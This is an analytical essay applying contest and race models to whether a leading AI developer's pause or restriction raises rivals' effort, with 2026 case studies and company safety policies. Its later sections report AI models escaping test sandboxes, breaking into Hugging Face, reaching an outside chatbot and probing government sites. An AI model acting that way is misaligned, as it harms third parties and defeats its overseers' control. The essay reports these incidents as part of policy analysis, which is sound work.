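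The exclusion principle depends on ratios of strengths, but ratios of benchmark scores mean little because the scores have an arbitrary zero point. Suppose the leader's model scores 82 percent on a test and the runner-up's scores 65 percent. If these scores were treated as strengths, the leader would be 1.26 times as strong as the runner-up, and removing it would raise total effort only if the third developer had at least 93 percent of the runner-up's strength. If the same scores were counted from 50 instead of zero, the leader would appear more than twice as strong as the runner-up.

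Rankings can also make developers look more alike than they are. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) models developers who divide investment among several capabilities and differ in how well they turn money into each one. A shared ranking can lead them all to invest in the same capabilities. Developers may then score similarly because they have worked on the same tests, while still differing widely in skills that the ranking doesn't measure.

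Funding, revenue and access to chips come closer to measuring strength, but they leave out how much a developer values winning, which is half of the ratio. A rich company with other profitable businesses may care less about leading in AI than a company that sells nothing else. Developers themselves can only estimate how much their rivals want to win, and errors in these estimates matter because effort depends on what developers believe about one another. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, note that a country that overestimates a rival's technology may invest too much in its own.

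### Room to spend more

If three contestants have strengths of 30, 16 and 15, the two weaker ones more than triple their combined effort when the strongest leaves. They can do this only if they have unused capacity or can acquire more.

AI developers say they are short of capacity. In Frontier Voices, a collection of executives' remarks, OpenAI's Greg Brockman names compute and energy as the true constraints. If every developer already runs all the chips it can get, the others could expand after the leader's exit only by buying the chips it no longer needs. That would transfer effort from one company to another, but total use of compute couldn't rise above its previous level while the supply of chips is fixed.

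Developers can, however, change what they use their chips for. In Gan's baseline, each lab devotes 50 percent of its compute to making models more capable, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to serving customers. A lab that stopped serving customers could raise its capabilities share to 95 percent without buying more chips. Suppose three labs of equal size start from this baseline and one leaves. If the other two stopped serving customers, total effort on capabilities would rise by 27 percent. The realistic increase is smaller, because customers bring in the money that pays for the chips and few companies would give them all up.

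Money limits some developers more than others. Axios says Google has a "cash moat" and cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI missed its own targets for revenue and users. A company with profits from another business could respond to a rival's exit at once, while one that depends on investors would first have to persuade them. Investors might be easier to persuade after the leader's exit because everyone else's odds would improve, or harder to persuade if they took the exit as a warning about the whole industry.

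Removing the leader can raise total effort even when the rivals' effort is limited. Suppose two rivals with strengths of 16 and 15 can each exert at most 6 units of effort, while the leader has no limit. The leader then needs to beat only 6. The leader averages 4.9 units, the runner-up stays out 80 percent of the time, and total effort is about 5.5. Without the leader, both rivals exert the full 6 units and the total more than doubles to 12, because they are no longer holding back from a contest they expect to lose.

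It would help to know whether the leader's rivals are holding back on spending now. Complaints about a shortage of chips suggest that the largest developers, at least, are not. A smaller developer that has given up on frontier models and turned to cheaper products would fit the theory better, and might return to frontier development if the leader left.

### Learning from the leader

In the 1993 model, the leader affects its rivals only by threatening to outbid them. In AI, followers also learn from the leader. They can study its published papers, imitate its products, train their own models on its models' answers and hire its staff. Some of this help would end if the leader left.

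Frontier Voices reports one executive's view that inventing something is about 100 times harder than copying it, and that Chinese labs such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are only months behind the Western frontier but have yet to show they can invent. The figure of 100 is rhetorical and comes from a competitor. But if copying is even a few times cheaper than inventing, each further step will cost followers more once the leader is gone, and a higher cost per unit of effort makes them weaker contestants.

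A moderate loss would cancel the exclusion principle's effect on total effort. In the field of 30, 16 and 15, if the rivals' costs rose by more than about 18 percent because they had nobody to learn from, excluding the strongest contestant would lower total effort instead of raising it. The rivals' own combined effort would still rise unless their costs more than tripled.

The leader's exit could also make its rivals stronger, because its researchers might join them and bring what they know. If this lowered the rivals' costs by 10 percent, total effort would rise to 16.1, nearly a third more than before the exit. What happens to the leader's staff and equipment may therefore matter as much as the gaps in strength. A company that goes bankrupt releases both, while one that stops training new models but continues its safety research and sales may release neither.

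Diffusion also affects how quickly followers catch up with a leader that halts. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a follower country advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion from the leader. After the leader halts, a follower that relies mostly on its own research closes the gap faster. This makes sense if diffusion lets followers absorb a share of the remaining gap, because they have less left to copy as they catch up.

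Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which every lab immediately publishes its findings about capabilities. No lab could then get ahead, so there would be little left to compete for, and all of them would slow to the pace they would have agreed on. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, so some competition remains. A leader that publishes a lot gives its rivals less reason to race but more ability to do so. If it left, they would have more reason to race but less ability.

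Countries might even offer such help in exchange for restraint. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. When the rewards of being ahead are high, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small. A leader that left the contest would no longer have new discoveries to offer.

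*Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* suggests why ordinary contest models miss these effects. The paper points out that in a Tullock contest with unequal efforts, more effort by the leader always lowers what the trailing contestant gains from trying harder. The model therefore assumes that a leader discourages the trailing contestant, and it leaves out any helpful effect the leader might have.

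### Models in which effort means neglected safety

Formal models of the AI race cover gaps between competitors in depth, but many define effort as taking risks instead of spending money. A developer that is short of chips can still skip safety tests, so the limits on spending don't apply to this kind of effort.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the teams' enmity towards one another.

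Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the top team leads the next by Δ. To overtake a top team with safety s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to s − Δ, which is then also its chance of success. If it accepts defeat, it gets s(1 − e). It is indifferent between the two when

s = Δ/e.

The top team can choose this level of safety, up to the maximum of 1, without tempting the second team to overtake it. The winner is therefore careful when its lead is large and abandons safety altogether when the teams are tied.

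The formula implies a result similar to the exclusion principle. When the leader leaves, the relevant gap becomes the one between the runner-up and the third team. The risk of disaster rises if that gap is smaller than both the leader's former lead and e. For example, if three teams have capabilities of 2.0, 1.2 and 1.1 and enmity is at its maximum (e = 1), the winner's safety is 0.8 and the risk of disaster is 20 percent. Without the leader, the winner's safety falls to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90 percent. Unlike in the all-pay auction, the remaining teams don't have to make up for the leader's lost effort, because only the winner's choice of safety affects the risk.

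The same formula gives no general reason to expect the risk to rise when the leader leaves. If three teams' capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, the gap between the first and second teams has the same distribution as the gap between the second and third. With e = 1, the average risk is then 75 percent before and after the leader leaves, and the departure is as likely to lower the risk as to raise it. If the top two teams are tied, removing one can't raise the risk, just as it can't raise total spending in the all-pay auction.

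Armstrong and colleagues also find that the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. No team can then identify a leader, and reducing the number of teams from three to two lowers the risk from 67 percent to 50 percent under the same assumptions.

Emery-Xu and colleagues, who study states that trade safety against performance, are less pessimistic about information. States that learn about their rivals may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically to win. The race is safer when states know everyone's capability than when they know only their own, unless a small lead in performance is nearly certain to bring victory. Such decisive races are usually the most dangerous, and the exclusion principle is also most likely to hold in them.

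A gap can also make a race more dangerous. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), two states gain knowledge of a technology at a fixed average rate, and each decides when to deploy it and how risky a version to use. Effort here means willingness to deploy something the state doesn't yet understand. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard's technology is too weak to win, the laggard waits and a gap is safer than a tie. If they are very hostile and the laggard has a fair chance of winning, it deploys what it has despite the risk. It would take less risk if it caught up, because it could then achieve the same performance more safely.

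This result reverses the discouragement effect, since the contestant that is behind takes the greater risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports similar evidence from an experiment in which pairs of people played rival companies over at least five rounds. In each round, the players chose safe or unsafe development, and whoever had made the most progress at the end won. Players who fell behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. If real developers behave like this, removing a dominant leader might make its rivals more cautious. But the experiment had only two players, so it can't show how two trailing companies would treat each other once the leader had gone.

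An older model, *To regulate or not* (2019), also treats unsafe development as a way to go faster. Developers who follow safety procedures pay a cost and advance more slowly, while those who skip the procedures risk a disaster that harms only themselves. In the other models described here, a disaster harms everybody, so a developer that expects to win has a further reason to be careful.

### Models in which effort means speed

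*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closer to the question of total effort by studying firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it takes part in the race, so it may as well try to win. According to the same article, if one firm credibly commits to moving slowly, its competitors should slow down too.

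Gan's numbers point in the same direction. Three labs each put 50 percent of their compute into capability research. If one nearly stops, the other two cut their shares to 35 percent, and the three together do less than half as much research as before. Each remaining lab's chance of winning the prize rises from one in three to about one in two, so it has more to lose from a catastrophe. This outweighs the slightly larger gain from speeding up.

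If there are only two labs from the start, their shares fall much further, to 11 percent. Most of this difference arises because Gan assumes that each of the two labs is responsible for half of the industry's risk instead of a third, which gives each more reason to be careful. If each lab's contribution to the risk is the same however many labs there are, Gan's formulas again give the two labs shares of about 35 percent.

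Gan finds that when one of three equal labs slows slightly, its rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times the business that every lab keeps. If it is worth less, they speed up. In this model, rivals are therefore more likely to take advantage of a small slowdown when the losers do well.

Fudenberg and Koh measure effort by how long each of two firms keeps advancing its technology before it stops for good. They assume that a firm's incentive to advance, relative to its profits, does not shrink as its rival advances. This assumption rules out the discouragement effect. If one firm never took part, the other would stop where a monopolist would, which is the least advanced frontier that any equilibrium of the two-firm race can produce.

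| Model | What effort means | Effect of a competitor leaving or slowing |
|---|---|---|
| Baye and colleagues | Money spent on lobbying | Total rises if a dominant leader leaves two close rivals |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Neglected safety | Risk rises if the next two teams are closer together than the top two were |
| *Safety Not Guaranteed* | Deploying a riskier version | Not modelled; a tie can be safer or more dangerous than a gap |
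| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Resources moved from safety to speed | Competitors slow down if one firm commits to slowing |
| Gan | Share of compute used for capability research | Rivals slow down after a large cut, but may speed up after a small one |
| Fudenberg and Koh | How long a firm keeps advancing | The other firm stops no later than it would have had to in the race |

The models of speed don't refute the exclusion principle, because they don't include the situation it describes. Gan's three labs have the same compute and technology, and Fudenberg and Koh's two firms are identical. Removing one of several equal contestants doesn't raise total effort in an all-pay auction either. A test would need at least three developers, one of them much stronger than the rest, and a shared risk of catastrophe. Armstrong and colleagues' model has all of these, but its teams can't choose how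 much to spend.

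## If the leading AI developer paused or was restricted

Rivals have reason to respond differently to each kind of pause or restriction. A developer may stop training new models, or finish a model and keep it from the public. A government may close a market to a developer or limit the chips it can buy. Only a permanent stop to training resembles the exclusion that Baye and colleagues studied. The other measures weaken the leader, take away part of its prize or exclude it temporarily.

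### Four kinds of restraint

A leader that stops training for good leaves the contest. In an all-pay auction with strengths of 30, 16 and 15, removing the strongest contestant raises total effort by 18 percent. But if the rivals are sure the leader will return before anyone wins, they have no reason to hurry. An AI developer that stops training also usually keeps selling its existing models, so it still has its income and customers.

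A developer that withholds a finished model has already made the effort to build it. Its staff can still use the model to build the next one, so the developer need not slow down. But it gives up income, and if it expects to withhold later models too, winning is worth less to it. Suppose the leader loses a fifth of the prize's value this way, so its strength falls from 30 to 24. The runner-up's average effort then rises to 5.33 and total effort rises to 13.33.

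Closing one market to the leader has a larger effect, because its rivals gain what it loses. A developer normally trains one model for the whole world, so the leader would keep training, but it could win only part of the prize. The closed market corresponds to the reserved prize in Dahm's model, with a regulator reserving it. Suppose this market makes up a fifth of the prize, and the leader, with a strength of 30, faces two rivals with a strength of 16 each. In Dahm's model, the leader's average effort hardly changes, rising from 8 to 8.2, but the rivals' combined effort rises from 4.27 to 7.36. The total reaches 15.56, close to the 16 that removing the leader completely would bring. Losing a single large customer, such as a government, has the same effect on a smaller scale.

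Limits on chips can raise their price or cap how many the leader gets. A higher price makes each unit of effort more expensive, which lowers the leader's strength. A cap limits the leader's effort however much it would pay for more chips. If the leader has enough chips for only 7 units of effort, using them all would give it a 23 percent chance of beating both rivals, which is worth exactly the 7 it would spend. With any fewer chips, it would do better to drop out, and the outcome would be the same as if it had been removed. That threshold is not far below the 8 units the leader averaged without restrictions.

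| Restraint on the leader | Rivals' combined effort | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.27 | 12.27 |
| Stops training for good | 14.53 | 14.53 |
| Stops training, but rivals are sure it will return in time | 4.27 | 12.27 |
| Withholds models and loses a fifth of the prize's value | 5.33 | 13.33 |
| Loses a market worth a fifth of the prize (rivals both 16) | 7.36 | 15.56 |
| Pays 20 percent more for each unit of effort | 5.12 | 13.12 |
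| Has chips for fewer than 7 units of effort | 14.53 | 14.53 |

Safety measures can raise a developer's costs, as more expensive chips would. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced monitoring that checks every token, or fragment of text, that its most capable models process in training. This adds about 20 percent to the computing required, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In the all-pay auction, if only the leader's costs rise, the runner-up's average effort rises by the same percentage, until the two are equally strong. A 20 percent increase would therefore reduce the leader's strength from 30 to 25 and raise the runner-up's average effort by 20 percent.

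In a lottery contest the rivals also work harder, but not by enough to raise the total. Making chips more expensive for the leader lowers total effort from 12.31 to 11.82, and removing the leader lowers it much further. So the prediction that rivals will work harder in response to a one-sided restraint is fairly robust, but whether total effort will rise depends on how much luck matters in AI research.

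### What developers have promised

Developers have published rules on when they would hold back and when a rival's behaviour would free them to proceed. Anthropic wrote the first such framework in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company then committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. This commitment did not depend on what others did.

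Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since 8 July 2026, argues that the danger to society depends on all developers together, and that if one stopped to improve its safety while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

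The policy still promises delay under narrow conditions. One promise applies when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Roughly, a model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI assistance has doubled the pace of progress in the field. When this promise applies, Anthropic will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument and is better protected than Anthropic. That delay would last until its own precautions were at least as strong as theirs. In a separate note on an earlier revision, Anthropic (2026) stressed that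 it remains free to pause in any other circumstances.

A leader that promises to pause only while it is ahead is also promising to resume once rivals get close. The theory suggests that rivals who expect this have less to gain from catching up than rivals who expect the leader to stay away, so a conditional pause might provoke less racing than a permanent one. But the leader would have to notice its rivals' progress in time, and developers keep their best models private for months. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions apply.

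OpenAI's clause applies when a rival is careless rather than when OpenAI has a lead. In the April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics immediately objected to the clause. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but on 1 September it was still applying the framework's thresholds to its newest model.

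Under Google DeepMind's 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's adoption of its protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

None of these clauses covers a stronger rival stopping. Anthropic has said what it would do if it were ahead or if all its close rivals were careful, and OpenAI has said what it would do if another developer were reckless. But a pause could trigger OpenAI's clause indirectly. If a careful leader withdrew and a less careful developer became the first to release a high-risk system, OpenAI could relax its own requirements. More developers might then exert effort in the sense of neglecting safety, even if none of them bought more chips.

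### Whether a careful leader's pause hands the race to others

Anthropic makes the argument that most directly opposes a pause by a single developer. It argues that others would reach the same capabilities anyway, with weaker protections, and that the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models and to show that safer methods work.

People who favour a pause can accept that other developers will carry on and still expect it to buy time. When the leader stops, the most advanced system in the world stops improving until a rival catches up. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, and its fastest rival then works a third faster than the leader did. A third is the most that removing the leader can raise the average highest effort in an all-pay auction. The rival would draw level with the paused leader after four and a half months, but would need 18 months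 to catch up with where the leader would have been without the pause.

Those assumptions favour the sceptic, because they treat pace as proportional to effort. In Gan's model, doubling the pace takes four times the computing power. A third more effort would therefore make the rival only about 15 percent faster, and the rival would need more than three years to overtake the path the leader was on. With strengths of 30, 16 and 15, removing the leader raises the highest effort by only 4 percent, and the rival would need about 11 years even if pace were proportional to effort. In this simple picture, a one-sided pause by a leader with a clear lead slows the frontier for a long time, even if total effort rises. It does not slow the frontier if the lead is tiny, or if the pause releases staff and chips that make the rivals faster than the leader was.

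The value of the delay depends on what happens during it. A few months would help a lot if researchers were close to solving a safety problem or governments were close to agreeing on rules. Otherwise, the pause mostly changes which developer finishes first, and the main consideration is how careful the leader is compared with the developer that replaces it.

The second part of Anthropic's argument applies better to a company that shuts down than to one that pauses training. When OpenAI held back its largest training run in August 2026, it continued smaller runs to study how its models behaved and to test its safeguards, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *突发！OpenAI下一代模型Astra项目生变* (2026). It also kept its products on sale. A developer in this position can pay for safety research and has recent models to study. It would stay near the frontier unless the pause lasted long enough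 for others to move well past it.

Critics also worry about broken promises. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi treats the February rewrite as a matter of trust, because Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to proceed when that would be dangerous. The theory partly supports this complaint. Rivals respond to what they expect a leader to do, and a developer that has dropped one promise will find it harder to convince them of the next, including a promise to return or to match their restraint.

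The leading developer's example may also influence its rivals. GovAI notes that 11 other companies adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published its first policy, and that these frameworks later served as a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A contest model in which rivals care only about the prize does not account for this kind of imitation. Companies that copied a strict policy may also copy a looser one.

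Finally, rivals may slow down instead of speeding up, as they do in Gan's model after a large cut by one of three equal labs. That result holds only if developers take the risk of catastrophe seriously, because a developer who sees no danger will treat a rival's pause only as a chance to get ahead.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

The closest thing to a real case happened at OpenAI. In July 2026, the company was testing the hacking ability of its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a stronger prototype, with the usual restrictions switched off. The system escaped from its isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026) reports that the system spent about four and a half days probing Hugging Face.

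On 7 August OpenAI also concluded that Astra, its next model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August, cited both developments as signs of growing risk. The company had suspended much of its work on Astra. It had also stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models intended for release for two weeks. Its largest planned training run remained on hold.

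The absence was short. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and described the stronger safeguards the company was preparing for the model's release.

A second pause followed on 25 September, after an agent in a test environment found a gap in the network filters and used it to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its latest models, but ChatGPT and its other public services ran as usual, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper 北京商报. The company decided to abandon the affected training run and begin a new one, so it would resume somewhat behind where it had stopped. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that the company would resume only once it had additional safeguards, and that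 it expected to pause again.

The exclusion principle would predict very little change in total spending from either episode, because everybody expected OpenAI to return. By Gan's estimate of what a month's lead is worth, a two-week delay lowers an even chance of winning to about 49 percent. Two weeks is also barely enough time for rivals to order chips, let alone install them. And it isn't clear that OpenAI was the leader, since Anthropic had already overtaken it in revenue from businesses.

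Rivals' behavior is also hard to interpret. A review of more than 141,000 security test runs found three cases in which Anthropic's models had got out of their test environments. 北京商报 reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training. So a close rival slowed down at about the same time as OpenAI. This fits Gan's prediction better than the exclusion principle's, but the more obvious explanation is that similar accidents at both companies prompted similar precautions.

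In August, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a 6,500-word essay in favour of spreading superintelligent AI as widely as possible instead of leaving it to a few companies. PYMNTS describes this position as close to the opposite of OpenAI's. Given its length, the essay was probably in preparation before OpenAI's announcement, and it doesn't show that Meta spent more because of the pause. The commentator Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the frontier as a whole looked "sort of paused" that month, although the developers had made no formal agreement.

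### A withheld model, a closed market and scarce chips

The clearest example of withholding came in April 2026, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, for use in securing their software, because the model was much better at hacking than its predecessors. Epoch AI, a research group, judged in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. About two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

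OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same April, but Anthropic's decision can't have prompted the work behind it, because developers plan and train such models over many months. If a rival had sped up in response, the signs would have come later, as larger chip orders or a bigger training run, and by then Fable 5 was on sale. The episode does show that withholding a model is different from pausing development, since Anthropic had a successor ready within two months.

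The European Union has the legal means to create the third case. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. In early December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. An investigation is far short of a ban, and even a ban might not match the theory, because it could exclude both of the two strongest developers and leave the European market to the third-strongest.

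The threat alone could already have some effect. If developers all spend more on compliance to keep their access, the effect on the race depends on who pays most. This effect would be hard to separate from those of other changes in 2026.

American export controls on advanced chips are older and more severe, but they hold back followers, because they restrict what Chinese developers can buy and the leading developers are American. In the model, weakening a runner-up lowers effort. If a leader with a strength of 30 faces a single rival, and controls cut that rival's strength from 16 to 12, total effort falls from 12.27 to 8.4. The leader's own effort falls from 8 to 6 because its rival is less of a threat.

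With a third contestant of strength 15, the same controls lower total spending only to 11.25, because the third contestant takes the runner-up's place. So controls on one country's developers may do little to reduce spending in a race among several American ones. They may even help some American developers directly, by leaving more chips for them to buy.

The controls also don't work as cleanly as changing one number. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told a Senate hearing in December 2026 that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing its chips, according to PBS News. A country that cannot buy chips may also value its independence more and spend more on building them, which would raise its strength again. We can't use the controls' effects on Chinese developers to predict how the followers would behave if the leader faced such limits.

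All these cases lack the same evidence, because no leading developer has left the frontier for long enough, and publicly enough, for its rivals to change their plans. Researchers would need to know how much computing power each rival was planning to use before the leader stopped and how much it used afterwards. Companies rarely disclose either figure.

### When more spending means more danger

If total effort did rise, the effect on the world's safety would depend partly on what the extra money bought. The 150 engineers Anthropic moved and OpenAI's monitoring are both development costs, but they are meant to lower the risk. Spending that includes them could rise while development became safer.

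Rivals might cut such work to move faster. In Gan's baseline, a lab that gave up safety research completely could raise the share of its computing power that goes into improving its models from 50 to 55 percent, which would make it about 5 percent faster. Dropping a monitoring system with a 20 percent overhead would make it about 10 percent faster. Neither gain would matter much to a developer far behind, but either might look decisive to two rivals that are almost level, and removing a dominant leader can leave such a pair at the front.

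The most dangerous shortcuts may not show up in the use of computing power. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Constantin reports that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained this by saying the company had underestimated what the model could do. Such carelessness requires no spending and saves a developer little time. Pressure from rivals makes it more likely, but so does underestimating a model, which a developer with no rivals could also have done.

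That accident also happened during testing, before any release, so a pause in training and testing would have prevented it, but withholding a finished model would not have. A leader's pause therefore first prevents the accidents that the leader might have caused, whatever its rivals do next.

If the danger from AI comes from a single system crossing some threshold before anyone knows how to control it, the highest effort matters more than the total. Removing the leader raises the highest effort less often than it raises the total, so the case for expecting a one-sided pause to backfire is weaker here. If the danger instead comes from the number of developers with risky systems, because any one of them might have an accident or let a criminal steal its model, the effort of the whole field matters. A leader's exit that draws a third developer back into the race would then increase the danger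 even if the most advanced system progressed no faster.

How careful the absent leader is can matter more than all of this. Suppose a careful leader would cause a disaster 5 percent of the time if it won the race, and its rivals 10 percent of the time. With strengths of 30, 16 and 15, the leader wins 73 percent of the time, so the overall risk is 6.3 percent. If it leaves, the risk rises to 10 percent, even if its rivals don't change their methods. Now suppose the leader is careless, with a risk of 15 percent. Its exit lowers the overall risk from 13.7 percent to 10 percent, although total effort rises by 18 percent. The harder race would have to push the rivals' risk above 13.7 percent to cancel the benefit.

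People who disagree about pausing often disagree about this comparison rather than about rivals' spending. Anthropic's policy assumes that the developer considering a pause is more responsible than those who would carry on. That may be true, but every developer has a reason to believe it of itself, and by this argument all of them should then continue. The argument also relies most on the judgement of the developer that would lose out by stopping.

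### One developer or all of them

A joint pause changes the rivals' incentives as well as the leader's. Under the exclusion principle, rivals spend more because they see a better chance of winning once the leader is gone. If they pause too, they gain nothing by hurrying.

The same precaution can therefore raise or lower total effort, depending on who adopts it. If only the leader adopts monitoring that raises its costs by 20 percent, total effort in the all-pay auction rises from 12.27 to 13.12. If all three developers adopt it, their strengths fall to 25, 13.3 and 12.5, and total effort falls to 10.22. They still spend the same share of the prize, but more of the money goes to monitoring and less to racing. A developer that introduces costly safeguards therefore has a good reason to want rules that require its rivals to do the same. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took roughly this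 position in August. 智东西 reports that he said the industry would eventually have to cooperate on common safety standards and that OpenAI would act alone until then.

A moderate spending cap on every contestant can raise total spending, as Che and Gale showed, so joint restraint does not always slow a race. If three developers had strengths of 30, 16 and 15 and all worked at the limit, their total effort would be lower than without a cap only if the cap were below about 4.1. A treaty that set a generous limit on each developer's chips might therefore encourage the weaker developers to compete for the lead.

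A complete pause avoids this problem but is hard to keep. If nobody else is competing, a developer could win the prize with very little effort, so each has a strong reason to cheat, and the others have to be able to detect it. An agreement that stopped training but let developers keep buying chips and hiring staff would also let them resume at a faster pace when it ended.

Who joins a pause matters as much as its terms. If the two strongest developers pause and the rest keep competing, total effort can rise by more than if only the leader paused. An agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic that left out Meta, Google and the Chinese developers might therefore have the same kind of effect as a one-sided pause.

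*How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) describes a different effect, which was central to the public debate in September 2026. Critics feared that a slowdown among the largest developers would consolidate their power just as others were trying to catch up. Siegler compared the mood in August to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake. The cars keep their order, and those critics object to the same effect among AI developers. In the auction model, by contrast, the leader would lose the most from cancelling the contest, because only the leader makes a profit on average. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both called for a slowdown. This could mean that they fear a catastrophe or that they expect to keep their customers during the slowdown, and the model can't be used to distinguish between these motives.

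American competition law is an obstacle to an agreement among companies to slow down. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported that day. They claimed that the public support of the companies' leaders for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption so that the companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The suit shows that a joint slowdown carries a legal risk that a one-sided pause does not. It isn't evidence that any developer slowed down, since a developer can call for restraint without changing its own plans.

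In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published the views of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

A government can impose equal rules on competitors without their agreement. Siegler mentions a White House plan to vet frontier models before general release, and a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a body that would test models from the whole industry. Either would delay the leader and its American rivals alike, but wouldn't bind developers abroad unless their governments took part. A rule that slowed only one country's developers would still be one-sided in the race between countries.

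President Trump rejected any slowdown on those grounds. Condon reports that after agreeing with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on the dangers of AI, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China by a lot and would keep it that way. Anthropic draws the opposite conclusion in its policy, where a large lead is one of the two situations in which the company promises to wait. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race, a team that is far ahead can also be careful without losing. A developer or country with a large lead can pause alone at little risk while the lead lasts, but those that are nearly level can stop safely only if they stop together.
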